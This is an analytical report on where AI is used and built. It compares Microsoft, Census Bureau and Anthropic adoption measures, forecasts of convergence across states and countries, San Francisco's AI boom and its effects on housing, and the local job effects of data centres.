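Nobody has an independent count of AI users by county, so Misra and colleagues could check their estimates only against each other. They refitted the model 51 times, each time leaving out one state or Washington DC and predicting AI use in its counties from the patterns of age and urban class in the rest of the country. Across 1,602 counties with more than 10,000 stable users, these predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full estimates and differed from them by 2.0 percentage points on average. Age and urban class therefore account for most of the differences between large counties, and the patterns hold in states left out of the fitting.

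The check can't show that the estimates are right, because both sets of numbers come from Microsoft telemetry and pass through the same corrections for broadband and devices. If Microsoft's rural users are unlike their neighbours, both sets will be wrong in the same direction. The researchers acknowledge this and add that people who opt out of data collection may differ from those who don't. Borrowing data from neighbouring counties improved predictions in California, Florida and Pennsylvania, but not in Texas or New York.

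The estimates are also better for groups of counties than for single rural ones. When there is little telemetry from a remote county, the model gives it a low estimate largely because other remote counties have low estimates. A ranching county where half the adults had started using AI would probably get about the same estimate as other ranching counties. This problem affects averages over hundreds of counties less, so the twofold gap between metropolitan and rural America is more credible than the estimate for any one county.

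A June 2025 Census Bureau survey gives some outside support. It asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the previous two months for any of eight purposes, such as finding facts or helping with schoolwork. The Atlanta Regional Commission, a planning agency, found that 56.1% of households nationally had done so, and that the rate was higher in all ten of the largest metros. Boston had the highest rate of the ten, and New York and Philadelphia had the lowest. Atlanta's 66.5% is based on 331 replies, with a margin of error of about five points either way, so the order of the cities is uncertain. But it would be unlikely for all ten to exceed the national figure if city households used AI no more than others.

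### Which cities' businesses use AI

The Census Bureau's survey of businesses produces a different ranking. In figures that Wink published in November 2026, Denver and Phoenix lead the large metros, each with about 36% of businesses using AI, followed by Washington DC at 34.8%. Dallas-Fort Worth is at 33.3%, Baltimore at 30.6% and Philadelphia at 26.9%, all above the national 24.6%. San Francisco is in the middle, and New York and Los Angeles are near the bottom. Of the 24 metros with an earlier reading, the rate rose in all but St. Louis and Riverside, California.

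The bureau publishes figures only for the 25 largest metros. San Jose, which federal statisticians treat as a separate metropolitan area from San Francisco, is too small to be included, so the ranking leaves out the county where many of the technology companies are. The ranking is therefore not evidence that businesses in Silicon Valley are lukewarm about AI.

A bigger omission is that the Census Bureau leaves businesses with locations in more than one metro out of every metro's total, and does the same for states. A bank with offices in New York and Chicago counts in the national rate but not in either city's. Such firms tend to be large, and large firms use AI most, so the omission probably lowers the figure for a headquarters city such as New York. Most of the remaining firms are small, and a corner restaurant counts as much as a law firm of 90 people. The survey also excludes government,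 so Washington's high rate comes from its contractors, law firms, lobbyists and other private employers.

The metro samples are small as well. About 20,000 businesses answer in a typical fortnight, so a metro with 1.5% of the country's employers would supply about 300 answers. If a quarter of those businesses use AI, the 90% margin of error is about four points in either direction, and the weighting makes it larger. An analysis by the office company WeWork, summarised in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*, shows how much the estimates vary. Phoenix fell from 30.1% in January 2026 to 21.5% in July, while Tampa gained 14.9 points. By the autumn, the Phoenix rate had risen by two thirds. It is much more likely that different businesses answered, particularly as the bureau replaced its entire sample in the summer, than that more than a quarter of the Phoenix businesses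 using AI gave it up in six months.

The increases are more reliable than the rankings. If each metro were as likely to go up as down, at least 22 of 24 would rise by chance only about once in 56,000 tries, so growth has clearly reached most large cities. Denver's top rank also looks real, because it recurs in separate samples. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Denver led the first metro ranking three years earlier, with about one in ten firms using AI, more than in San Francisco or Seattle. The national rate was then 4.4%.

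The state figures rest on more replies and broadly agree with the metro ranking. Voronoi put Colorado first at 23.2% in early 2026, followed by Arizona at 22.9% and Washington DC at 22.5%. West Virginia was last at 10.8%, and the national average was 18.2%. In the bureau's pooled supplement of 117,000 replies, the rate was 14% in New York, 19% in California and 20% in Texas, according to a North Carolina Department of Commerce comparison that put its own state at about 19%.

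### Where people use Claude

Anthropic (2026) measured how much people use Claude. It drew a random sample of a million conversations from free, Pro and Max accounts between 13 and 20 November 2025. The top five states accounted for 50% of US use but only 38% of the working-age population, so they used Claude roughly 1.6 times as much per working-age person as the rest of the country. The Gini coefficient across states was 0.32, down from three months before.

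Income explains the differences between states much less well than it explains those between countries. The mix of jobs explains them better, with the share of a state's workers in computer and mathematical occupations accounting for nearly two-thirds of the variation in the index. Anthropic estimates that a state where this share is 1% higher (3.03% of workers instead of 3%, say) has 0.36% more use per person. By that estimate, a state with twice the share of another would have about 28% more use per person.

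The two-thirds figure describes differences between states, not the share of use that comes from programmers. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 34% of the sampled conversations, and the next largest group, education, made up 15%. States with many programmers also tend to have many other people whose work suits a chatbot. Anthropic tested this by comparing each state's mix of occupations with the mix of tasks people bring to Claude, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Use per person was higher in states where the two mixes matched more closely. It tends to be higher where there are many designers and writers, and lower where there are many drivers and warehouse workers.

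### Why the rankings differ

Dividing each state's rate by the national rate puts the sources on roughly the same scale, so that 1 is the national average in every column. The Microsoft figures are for early 2026 and the Census figures for the winter of 2025–26. The Claude figures, from Axios' *Colorado cracks top 10 in U.S. for AI use* (2025), are for August 2025.

| | People using AI (Microsoft) | Businesses using AI (Census Bureau) | Amount of Claude use (Anthropic) |
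|---|---|---|---|
| Washington DC | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Utah | 1.2 | at least 1.1 | 3.8 |
| California | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| New York | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Colorado | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The Claude column has by far the widest range, presumably because Anthropic's index also reflects how much each person uses Claude. California has only about a tenth more AI users per head than the country as a whole, but it had twice the Claude use. Either Californians who use AI use it much more than users elsewhere, or they are more likely to choose Claude over rivals such as ChatGPT. Both are plausible in a state full of programmers, and the data can't separate them. The first would suggest that heavy use is concentrated in technology hubs even though adoption is widespread.

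The most extreme values in that column need careful interpretation. Washington DC and Utah have small populations, so a modest number of heavy users can raise the index. Washington also has many commuters, and someone who lives in Maryland but uses Claude at work in the city may add to the city's use without adding to its population.

New York's figure for businesses is low while its other figures are higher because the measures count different things. If a bank has 10,000 staff in Manhattan and branches in other metros and states, Microsoft can count every employee who uses AI, but the Census Bureau leaves the bank out of New York's total while including the city's many restaurants and shops. In Colorado, by contrast, residents use AI at about the average rate, but businesses use it at the highest rate in the country, perhaps because a large share of them are small professional firms.

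The rankings therefore measure different things. Microsoft's is the most useful for judging whether ordinary people in a place have taken up AI, despite its flaws. The Census figures describe small and medium-sized local employers better than they describe a city's workforce. Anthropic's figures come closest to measuring intensity of use, but only for one product that programmers favour.

### Jobs, age and distance from a city

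AI use varies by type of work in all the sources. Counties with more professional, information and finance jobs have more AI users, and states with more technical workers use Claude more. In the July 2026 business survey, 43.7% of information firms, 37.6% of professional and technical firms, and 36.0% of finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with 21.7% of all businesses. The sources have different weaknesses, so a shared error is unlikely to explain the pattern.

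Age differences appear in every source that counts people. Microsoft's results for college towns are consistent with surveys in which young adults use AI several times as often as people near retirement. Anthropic classed 19% of Claude conversations as coursework. The business survey can't show an age gap because it doesn't collect employees' ages.

Microsoft's estimates show a large gap in AI use between urban and rural areas, and the household survey supports this. The gap is less clear among businesses. State figures suggest some rural lag, with West Virginia last and the Plains and much of the rural South behind. But businesses in big cities aren't reliably more likely to use AI than those elsewhere. In July, only 15 of the 25 largest metros were above the national rate.

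Part of the urban-rural gap must come from the jobs people do. If 60% of office workers and 15% of everyone else used AI, wherever they lived, a city where 45% of workers have office jobs would have a rate of 35%, and a rural county where 25% do would have a rate of 26%. In this invented example, the gap is nine points even though rural and city workers in the same kind of job use AI at the same rate. Microsoft reports a gap of nearly 17 points. Lavista Ferres says it remains after controlling for age, income and demographic make-up, but those controls don't include occupation, so it is still unknown how much of the gap would remain between a rural accountant and an urban one.

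*How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports that 86% of 2,474 small-business owners surveyed by the bank Goldman Sachs use AI in their workplaces. That is nearly four times the Census rate for small firms, and the sample explains much of the difference. All the owners had taken part in Goldman's 10,000 Small Businesses training programme, so they had sought help with running a company, and they chose to answer the survey. The result is therefore very weak evidence about AI use by the average plumber or florist.

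The survey is more useful for comparing regions, because the owners went through the same programme everywhere. The rate was 86% in Texas, 88% around Washington DC and 93% in Florida. With 185 owners from Texas and only 69 from Florida, differences of that size could easily be chance, so they don't support Scribner's claim that use varies "dramatically by state". Location seems to matter little among owners who are keen on new ways of running a business. Most owners (73%) paid $100 a month or less for AI.

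*London races ahead of the rest of the UK in effective AI adoption* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that how deeply British firms use AI differs by region, according to research by the bank NatWest. Across the UK, 44% of businesses use AI, but only 6% of those say it is transforming how they operate. In London, 83% of the firms that use AI report greater efficiency and 81% report stronger innovation. Only a quarter of firms outside London and the south-east have made AI part of their core processes and decisions. These are managers' own judgements, and firms that have spent heavily on AI have some reason to say it was worthwhile.

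NatWest attributes the region's lead to its finance, professional services, technology and life sciences firms. Apart from life sciences, these are similar to the industries associated with high use in American counties. London is also the centre of Britain's AI industry, so we can't tell from a comparison of regions whether its firms gain from having AI developers nearby or do work that AI is good at. Few AI models are built in Washington DC, yet a larger share of its working-age people use AI than in any other large American metro area, which is a reason to favour the second explanation.

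## Are the places that lag catching up?

In early 2026, a working-age person in a rural American county was half as likely to use AI as one in a metropolitan county. That gap matters much less if it closes in five years than if it lasts fifty. Evidence from earlier technologies suggests that closing it would take about fifty years, while Anthropic's first estimate for AI was two to five.

### How earlier technologies spread

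Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, tracked 1,286 technologies through job advertisements. To identify the technologies, they searched about three million American patents for two-word phrases that appeared in heavily cited patents but not in a large collection of American texts from before 1970. They kept a phrase only if its Wikipedia page was organised like a page about a technology, with sections on uses or types, so they included "fingerprint sensor" but not "greenhouse gases". They dated each technology to the year when patents mentioning it took off, and called the urban areas that together produced at least half of its patents over the next ten years its "pioneer locations". By these rules, machine learning emerged in 1994, and its pioneer locations were New York, Seattle, San Jose and San Francisco.

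The economists then searched about 200 million online job advertisements, mostly from 2010 to 2019, and found 51 million that mentioned one of the technologies. For each technology, they divided an urban area's share of these advertisements by its share of all advertisements. Anthropic's usage index is calculated in the same way, by dividing a place's share of conversations by its share of working-age people. To measure how unevenly a technology's jobs were spread over 917 urban areas, they used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is zero when every area has its proportionate share.

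This measure fell by an average of 1.85% of its starting value each year. At that rate it would reach zero after 54 years, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of about 50 years. For the technologies that companies discuss most with their investors, a comparison of older and newer technologies gave 82 years. Both figures are straight-line extrapolations far beyond the data, because the advertisements cover only a decade and few of the technologies were more than 30 years old.

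How quickly other places caught up depended heavily on the kind of job. Pioneer locations start with far more than their share of the jobs, and Kalyani and colleagues estimate that this advantage takes 45 years to disappear in occupations where most workers have degrees, compared with 31 years where few do. The unevenness across places fell by 3.6% a year for jobs that involve using a technology, but by only 1.4% a year for jobs in researching, developing or producing it. The pioneers' lead in research, development and production jobs showed no statistically clear decline. The economists give the example of smartphones, which firms still develop mainly in Silicon Valley but people sell and repair all over the country.

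The economists separated the two kinds of job by searching advertisements for key phrases such as "to design". When they checked 1,000 advertisements by hand, they found that the method had classified only about two thirds correctly. These errors mix the two groups and make them look more alike, so the true difference is probably larger than the measured one.

If AI follows the same pattern, the work of building it will stay near San Francisco for decades while jobs that use it spread. The 50-year figure is a poor guide to how fast people will start using chatbots, though. These data include a job only once an employer advertises it, but an accountant in Nebraska can start using ChatGPT without any new job being advertised. The economists also point out that advertisements stop mentioning a technology once it becomes ordinary, and that the data don't cover jobs a technology destroyed.

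### Anthropic's forecast for American states

In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude use per person could be equal across the American states within two to five years, about ten times faster than earlier technologies had spread. It based the estimate on each state's usage index in August and November 2025.

The calculation rests on a simple model of convergence, the narrowing of differences between places because those that started behind grow faster. Anthropic assumes that every state is heading for an index of 1, which means use in proportion to its working-age population. Each quarter, a state's new index equals its old one raised to the power β, a number between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight proportion:

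ln(new index) = β × ln(old index)

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the logarithm of a state's index measures how far the state is from proportionate use. States with indexes of 2 and 0.5 are equally far from it, on opposite sides. If β is 0.9, the distance shrinks by a tenth each quarter.

If the gap shrinks to β times its size each quarter, its half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(β) quarters. Anthropic chose β = 0.99 to represent the technologies of the last century, which gives a half-life of 69 quarters, or a little over 17 years. A simple regression of the November indices on the August ones gave a β of about 0.77, which implies a half-life of about 2.65 quarters, or eight months.

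### Why the simple estimate is too fast

Anthropic estimates a state's index from a sample of a million conversations from around the world. A small state contributes few of them, so its estimate can differ from its true index by chance. Suppose Vermont's true index is 1 in both August and November, but the August sample happens to include some unusually heavy users from Vermont and puts the index at 1.2. The November sample probably won't include as many, so the estimate will drop back toward 1. Vermont will seem to have converged although nobody there has changed their habits. The reverse happens to a state whose August estimate is too low by chance.

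This problem is called attenuation bias. In the simplest case, the regression gives the true β multiplied by the share of the variation in August's readings that is real. If 13.5% of the variation were luck, a true β of 0.89 would come out as 0.77.

Anthropic's correction uses an instrumental variable, something that predicts a state's August index but is unrelated to random error in the August sample. Anthropic chose the match between a state's mix of occupations and the mix of tasks that people bring to Claude. It first predicted each state's August index from this match, then related the November index to the predicted August index instead of the measured one. Since the occupation figures don't come from the conversation sample, a few heavy users in Vermont can't influence the prediction.

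The correction raised β to 0.89, or to 0.86 when Anthropic gave states with more working-age people more weight. Small differences in β matter a great deal over several years:

| β | What it represents | Half the gap closes in | 90% of the gap closes in | An index of 2 falls in one year to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Benchmark for earlier technologies | 17 years | 57 years | 1.95 |
| 0.89 | Corrected estimate | 18 months | 4.9 years | 1.54 |
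| 0.86 | Corrected, weighted by population | 14 months | 3.8 years | 1.46 |
| 0.77 | Simple estimate | 8 months | 2.2 years | 1.28 |

The corrected estimates are also less precise. The 0.89 differs from 1 only at the 10% significance level, a lenient standard, and the 0.86 doesn't meet even that. The data are therefore fairly compatible with the states hardly converging.

The Gini coefficient across states, which fell from 0.37 in August to 0.32 in November, is better evidence of some narrowing. Sampling error of about the same size in both months would push β below 1, but it would not reduce the measured gap between states, so the fall suggests that the gap really did shrink. Anthropic noted that another fall of 0.05 every quarter would bring equality in roughly two years, although there is no particular reason to expect a steady fall.

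The claim that AI is spreading ten times faster also relies on two measures that aren't directly comparable. Kalyani and colleagues measured jobs across 917 urban areas, while Anthropic measured chatbot conversations across the states. Differences between small areas nearly always look larger than differences between large ones, and chatbot use can spread without any hiring.

### The revised forecast

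In March 2026, after a new sample from 5 to 12 February, Anthropic changed its forecast to five to nine years. States with low use were still gaining on the others, but more slowly. If Anthropic again meant closing 90% of the gap, the new range corresponds to a β between about 0.89 and 0.94.

The leading states' share of use was still falling. The top five states' share of per-person use dropped from 30% in August to 24% in February, and the top ten's dropped from 40% in November to 38% in February. These shares adjust for population, so a small state can count for as much as California. This makes them much lower than the top five's 50% share of all conversations. If use per person were the same in all 50 states and Washington DC, any five of them would have about 10% of the total and any ten about 20%.

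The forecast is not very firm, since it moved from "two to five" to "five to nine" after one more quarter of data. Anthropic (2026) did not update it in its June report, which used continuous sampling instead of the earlier one-week samples.

A deeper problem is the assumption that every state is heading for an index of 1. Differences in the share of computer and mathematical workers account for nearly two thirds of the variation between states. Unless those differences shrink, or Claude becomes as useful to truck drivers as it is to programmers, states will probably settle at different levels. Suppose a state with many programmers has an index of 2 and will eventually settle at 1.5. If it drops to 1.75 in a quarter, the formula gives a β of about 0.81 and predicts that 90% of its gap from 1 will close in under three years, but the state will stop halfway. Convergence would look fast at first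 and then slow down. This matches what happened between the two reports, but an early estimate that was too optimistic would produce the same pattern.

Programmers may also have made the states look more alike by switching products. Anthropic's state index covers conversations on its chat service, Claude.ai. Between August and February, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in traffic through Anthropic's programming interface, where its coding agent, Claude Code, accounts for much of the activity. If programmers in Washington state moved their work from the chat window to Claude Code, the state's index would fall toward 1 even if they were using Claude more. The instrumental variable can't correct for this, because it is built from the same occupations. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the convergence this explains.

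The Census Bureau's survey of businesses provides a rough check from a different source. The share of Denver businesses using AI was more than twice the national rate in 2023 and about one and a half times it by the autumn of 2026, though the bureau's switch to a broader question may explain some of the change. Over the same period, Denver's lead grew from under 6 percentage points to over 11. Whether the rest of the country is catching up with Denver depends on whether one looks at the ratio or the difference, and the figures for countries are ambiguous in the same way.

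### Rich and poor countries

Anthropic found that countries were not converging in their use of Claude. The distribution barely changed between August and November 2025, and by February 2026 it had become slightly more concentrated, with the top 20 countries' share of per-person use rising from 45% to 48%.

Claude use also varies far more between countries than between American states. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic gave Singapore a usage index of 4.6 and Canada 2.9, compared with 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Working-age people in Singapore therefore used Claude about 17 times as much per person as those in India. Across countries, 1% more GDP per person goes with about 0.7% more Claude use per person. On that pattern, a country ten times as rich as another would have about five times as much use per person.

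Low income may not hold people back directly. According to Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), Microsoft attributes the divide to unequal access to the internet, electricity and basic digital skills, and to models that have worked better in English than in other languages. Poor countries tend to be short of the first three, but the language barrier can fall without anyone becoming richer, and there are signs that it is falling. In *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), Microsoft says faster adoption in Asia is partly due to better performance in Asian languages, and names South Korea, Thailand and Japan as the countries that moved most in the first quarter.

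AI adoption kept rising in South Korea, Japan and Thailand in the second quarter of 2026. The share of working-age people using AI rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in South Korea and from 22.5% to 24.7% in Japan, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a report on Microsoft's figures by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Thailand's share rose from 12.4% to 13.4%, the Thai news agency สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ (2026) reported. All three remain below Singapore's 64.3%, but Thailand's share grew by 8% in three months and Japan's by nearly 10%.

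Microsoft describes a widening worldwide divide in AI adoption. The gap between the "Global North", its term for the richer economies, and the "Global South", the rest, grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points during 2025 (Microsoft, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, adoption was 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South, a gap of 12.1 points. In the second quarter, the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, a gap of 12.6 points.

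The ratio between Northern and Southern adoption barely changed, from 1.79 in the first quarter to 1.78 in the second. Adoption grew over the quarter by about 5.2% in the South and 4.7% in the North, although rounding could account for the difference. When two rates grow by the same percentage, the higher one gains more points, so the gap in points will keep widening until the South grows noticeably faster or the North begins to run out of new users. With adoption at 28.8%, the North still has many potential new users.

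Although its rate of use is lower, the South has roughly two thirds of the world's AI users, which neither version of the gap shows. A far larger majority of users live outside any technology hub. Microsoft puts use at 28.8% of working-age people in the North, 16.2% in the South and 18.8% worldwide, which implies that about four fifths of working-age people live in the South.

Anthropic's finding that use is becoming more concentrated doesn't contradict the stable ratio in Microsoft's data, because Anthropic measures how much people use Claude, while Microsoft measures how many people use any AI tool. The timing of Anthropic's samples may also matter. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Coursework makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries, so student holidays could have reduced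 use more there than in rich countries. The rise in concentration from 45% to 48% between two single weeks is small enough that the holidays could have contributed to it.

### Equal use and equal benefit

Equal use of Claude wouldn't necessarily mean equal use of AI, since the index leaves out rival products. People also use Claude for different purposes. As the number of users grew in early 2026, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, with more questions about sport, the weather and home maintenance. Anthropic interprets this as a normal adoption curve, in which technical users with valuable tasks come first and casual users follow. A state could therefore reach an index of 1 through casual use that does little for its economy.

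People who started early may also get more out of each conversation. Anthropic found that users who had signed up at least six months earlier had conversations about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those of newer users. Some of this gap came from the experienced users' choice of tasks. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 after further adjustments for the model, the country and the type of use. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and people who got poor results may have given up before six months, so the comparison probably somewhat overstates the benefit of experience. If practice does improve results, places that adopt late will get less from the same amount of use for a while. But they can make up six months of practice much more easily than a pioneer location's 45-year lead in skilled jobs.

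In poorer countries, the same amount of AI use may replace more of what workers do. For its June report, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. The average answer was about 10 percentage points higher in lower-income countries than in high-income ones. Respondents in lower-income countries were also more worried about people losing their jobs, and Anthropic had found earlier that users there hand over whole tasks more often, even when the tasks are similar. Respondents were regular Claude users and included a much larger share of programmers and managers than the overall workforce, so their answers are weak evidence about farmers or shopkeepers in the same countries.

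## Who gains and who pays where AI is built?

Far fewer places build AI than use it. *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), a report by the Brookings Institution think tank, scored 195 American metropolitan areas on 14 measures of AI talent, innovation and adoption, and sorted them into six tiers. San Francisco and San Jose are the top tier, and 28 "star hubs" are the second. Those 30 areas had about two thirds of the country's AI-related job advertisements, according to a follow-up, *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven*.

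The 30 largest metros have a little under half of the population, so they will have a large share of almost any kind of office job. The Bay Area is the outlier, with about 2% of Americans and 13% of the advertisements. Brookings put 79 other metros in a tier it calls "nascent adopters", which have little AI talent or research but a fair amount of business use.

The Bay Area's share was higher in an earlier count by Brookings, which found nearly a quarter of the advertisements for generative AI jobs there in the year to July 2023. That count left out other kinds of AI work, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that hiring has spread.

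The property company CBRE counts AI-skilled workers instead of job advertisements. Its August 2026 figures, in *Rapid Growth of AI-Related Jobs Strengthens Top North American Markets* (2026), show that 37% of American AI jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington DC. The Bay Area has 98,699, about 15% of the national total. It added more than 20,000 in a year but needed about 30,000 to match the 45% growth across the US and Canada, so its share of AI workers is probably falling. No other metro area has nearly as many.

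AI funding is much more concentrated than AI workers. Bay Area companies received 75% of American AI funding in 2025 and 60% of the world's, according to the Bay Area Council Economic Institute, the research arm of a business association. *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026) reports, using PitchBook data, that Anthropic and OpenAI received more than half of California's venture capital in 2026. The geography of AI investment therefore depends heavily on where those two companies have their headquarters.

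### Three technology booms in San Francisco

San Francisco has had three technology booms since the late 1990s. The current one is the largest by investment and the only one in which the city lost jobs. Ted Egan, the city's chief economist, compared the three booms in August 2026 in *AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery* (Egan, 2026).

| | 1997–2000 | 2011–13 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
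| Bay Area venture capital, in 2025 dollars | about $130 billion | about $65 billion | $405.5 billion |
| Change in the city's technology jobs | +17,175 | +19,800 | −17,900 |
| Change in all the city's jobs | +42,300 | +87,100 | −46,900 |

Egan had given a larger figure in April, when he told a panel that the city had lost more than 30,000 technology jobs in three years, nearly all of its total job losses, according to Mission Local (2026). In the August figures, which use a stated list of industries, technology accounts for less than 40% of the total. Either way, the city lost technology jobs while investors put six times as much money into the region as in 2011–13.

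In October 2025, the city controller's office, where Egan works, reported in *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2025) that technology employment was still falling, but more slowly than in 2023 or 2024. By the summer of 2026, technology employment was growing modestly. Unemployment fell from 4.3% in December to 3.7% in June. *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (2026) describes an accelerating economy driven mostly by AI investment, but most of the past year's new jobs were in health care and tourism.

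Egan gives two main reasons why so much money has produced so few jobs. One is that the rest of the city's technology sector shrank at the same time, and he thinks AI was probably part of the cause. CBRE also found that the number of technology workers across the region has fallen by 6% since 2022, while the number with AI skills has grown. CBRE's count of 20,000 added AI jobs includes existing jobs that employers converted to AI work, so employers must have hired fewer than 20,000 people from outside.

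Egan's other reason is that AI companies are leaner and more capital-intensive than earlier technology firms. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in late September 2026. Its IPO in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), or about $15 million per employee. Software companies of the 2010s spent most of their money on staff and offices. AI developers also spend heavily on computing power, and that money goes to chip makers and data centres. Egan's chart of the industry marks the chip designers Nvidia and AMD as "not in SF".

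Established companies have also moved their payrolls elsewhere. On average, technology firms based in San Francisco paid 44% of their wages there in 2021 and 11% in 2024. A firm with 50 staff may count as much in this average as one with 5,000, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a steep fall. The fall is also consistent with the change in office space, as tenants gave up about 7.5 million square feet more than they took on over the three years, when leases from the previous boom ran out.

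The AI jobs that do exist pay extremely well. Santa Clara County, which includes San Jose, added only 1.5% to its payrolls in a year, but average wages there rose 10.5% to nearly $199,000, according to Santa Cruz Works' *Silicon Valley Outperforms, But for How Long?*. Manufacturing pay rose 23%.

### Share wealth and rents

The boom has so far affected most residents mainly through housing prices. Average stock-based pay at OpenAI reached $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Tech Brew's *The new tech elite is here*. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that Anthropic was valued at about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026. Investors outside San Francisco own much of the company, but the IPO also made millionaires of thousands of people, many of whom live in or near the city.

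Kaufman, a property developer, cites reports that employees of AI companies were already borrowing against their private shares to make cash offers on houses. The city's median single-family house sold for $2.39 million in October 2026, 29% more than a year earlier, and 40 homes sold for more than $5 million, the most in any month in three decades of records. A median can jump when expensive houses make up more of the sales, even if no single house gains that much value. The controller's office, using Zillow data, found slower but still double-digit price growth in the city, while prices fell across California.

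Larger down payments also point to new wealth. In San Francisco, San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, where AI employers cluster, the median buyer now puts down 25% of the price, up from 20% or 21% in 2020–22. The median has stayed at 20% in nearby counties with fewer AI employers, according to La Vie Zine's *AI wealth is already changing San Francisco's housing market* (2026), a repost of a Yahoo Finance story. The extra five points come to about $66,000 on the region's median home. But the rise began just before AI came into wide use, so AI can't account for all of it.

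About two thirds of San Franciscans rent, and so gain nothing from higher house prices. Asking rents rose 14% between March and July 2026. On 10 September, Mayor Daniel Lurie declared a rent emergency. The blog post *The Value of Your Absence* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that median rents had risen about 26% in a year and that landlords' eviction warnings had climbed from 1,033 to 1,488. The declaration has no legal force of its own, but Lurie proposed six ordinances and more than $30 million in spending alongside it.

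The Yahoo story gives a much smaller rise in rents, 6.3% in the year to October. If the two figures measured the same thing, rents would have fallen by about 15% in the early autumn, and nobody reported that. The lower figure probably covers the wider metropolitan area, where rents have risen less than in the city. Even 6.3% stands out, because national rents were nearly flat.

Some of the increase is a recovery from the pandemic rather than an effect of AI. San Francisco's rents fell more than any other American city's during the pandemic, and at the start of 2026 they were still below their 2019 level after inflation, the San Francisco Controller's Office found. In April, Egan was puzzled that the apartment market was so strong when the job market was so weak. His best guess was that technology workers who had left for Miami or Austin were coming back, whether or not anyone in the city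 was hiring. They would be competing for a stock of housing that barely grows, and the controller's office had seen no sustained increase in building permits by June.

The AI boom has not closed San Francisco's budget gap either. In April the city faced a two-year deficit of $643 million, and the mayor's office had sent layoff notices to 127 city employees.

### Jobs in the counties that host data centres

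Much of the money that AI companies raise in San Francisco ends up in data centres elsewhere. The usual way to estimate a data centre's effect on the local economy is an input–output model, which traces spending from one industry to the next. The model counts direct jobs in building and running the site, indirect jobs at suppliers, and induced jobs, which appear when all these workers spend their wages in shops and restaurants. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that the total can be far larger than the number of people the project employs. The total is also a gross figure, because the model doesn't subtract jobs that would have existed anyway.

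The consulting arm of Brazil's Getulio Vargas Foundation estimated that a 100-megawatt AI data centre would cost about R$25 billion, create about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and sustain about 1,860 afterwards, roughly 85% fewer. *Data Centers* (2026) reports these figures and notes that a data centre company and an energy company commissioned them. Mayors in the US tend to expect fewer permanent jobs. De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000 people, expects 150 to 200, according to Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*.

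In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) studied 93 counties that received their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. To estimate what would have happened without the data centre, they compared each county with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of counties without data centres, chosen so that its employment had followed the same path as the host county's before the opening. Any gap in employment after the opening is their estimate of the data centre's effect.

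The method matters because developers tend to choose counties that are already growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host county goes from 100,000 private-sector jobs to 115,000 in five years, while the average county of the same size goes to 103,000. By a simple comparison, the data centre added 12,000 jobs. But if a mixture of counties that had previously been growing as fast as the host reaches 111,000, the data centre added 4,000. Bahar and Wright, in an article for the trade magazine Site Selection, estimated that the simple comparison exaggerates the gain by a factor of three, and noted that some industry-sponsored reports had exaggerated in this way.

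Where data centres are built, private employment rises by an estimated 4% to 5% over five to six years, and employment in the information sector by 22%. The information-sector gain comes almost entirely from "hyperscale" sites, which the largest cloud and AI companies run for themselves. Sites that rent space to many customers bring construction work and a modest number of permanent jobs. These figures may be somewhat high, because the method can't rule out that something else arrived with the data centre, such as a new power line that also attracted a factory.

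Workers in host counties may not earn more. The researchers' summary for Brookings reports no effect on wages and a 2% to 5% rise in home prices, which would leave tenants there slightly worse off. Straight Arrow's account of the same research reports that wages rose by 3% to 4%. Until that conflict is resolved, the effect on jobs is better evidence of a local gain than the wage findings.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) used a different method, a shift–share design, in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*. They predicted data center growth in each county from national growth and the county's existing characteristics, then studied only the predicted part. This removes much of the effect of developers choosing counties for their own reasons. They also found lasting gains in employment and the number of businesses, with the construction effect strongest in the early years.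 House prices and water use rose too.

Two studies with different methods found that host counties gain some jobs on average. But Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech found that metropolitan counties capture most of the benefits while many rural hosts see little improvement, according to Benzinga. This is probably because a city already has the electrical contractors, equipment suppliers and restaurants where the money gets spent. In a remote county, much of it leaves with the visiting crews.

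### Taxes, electricity and opposition

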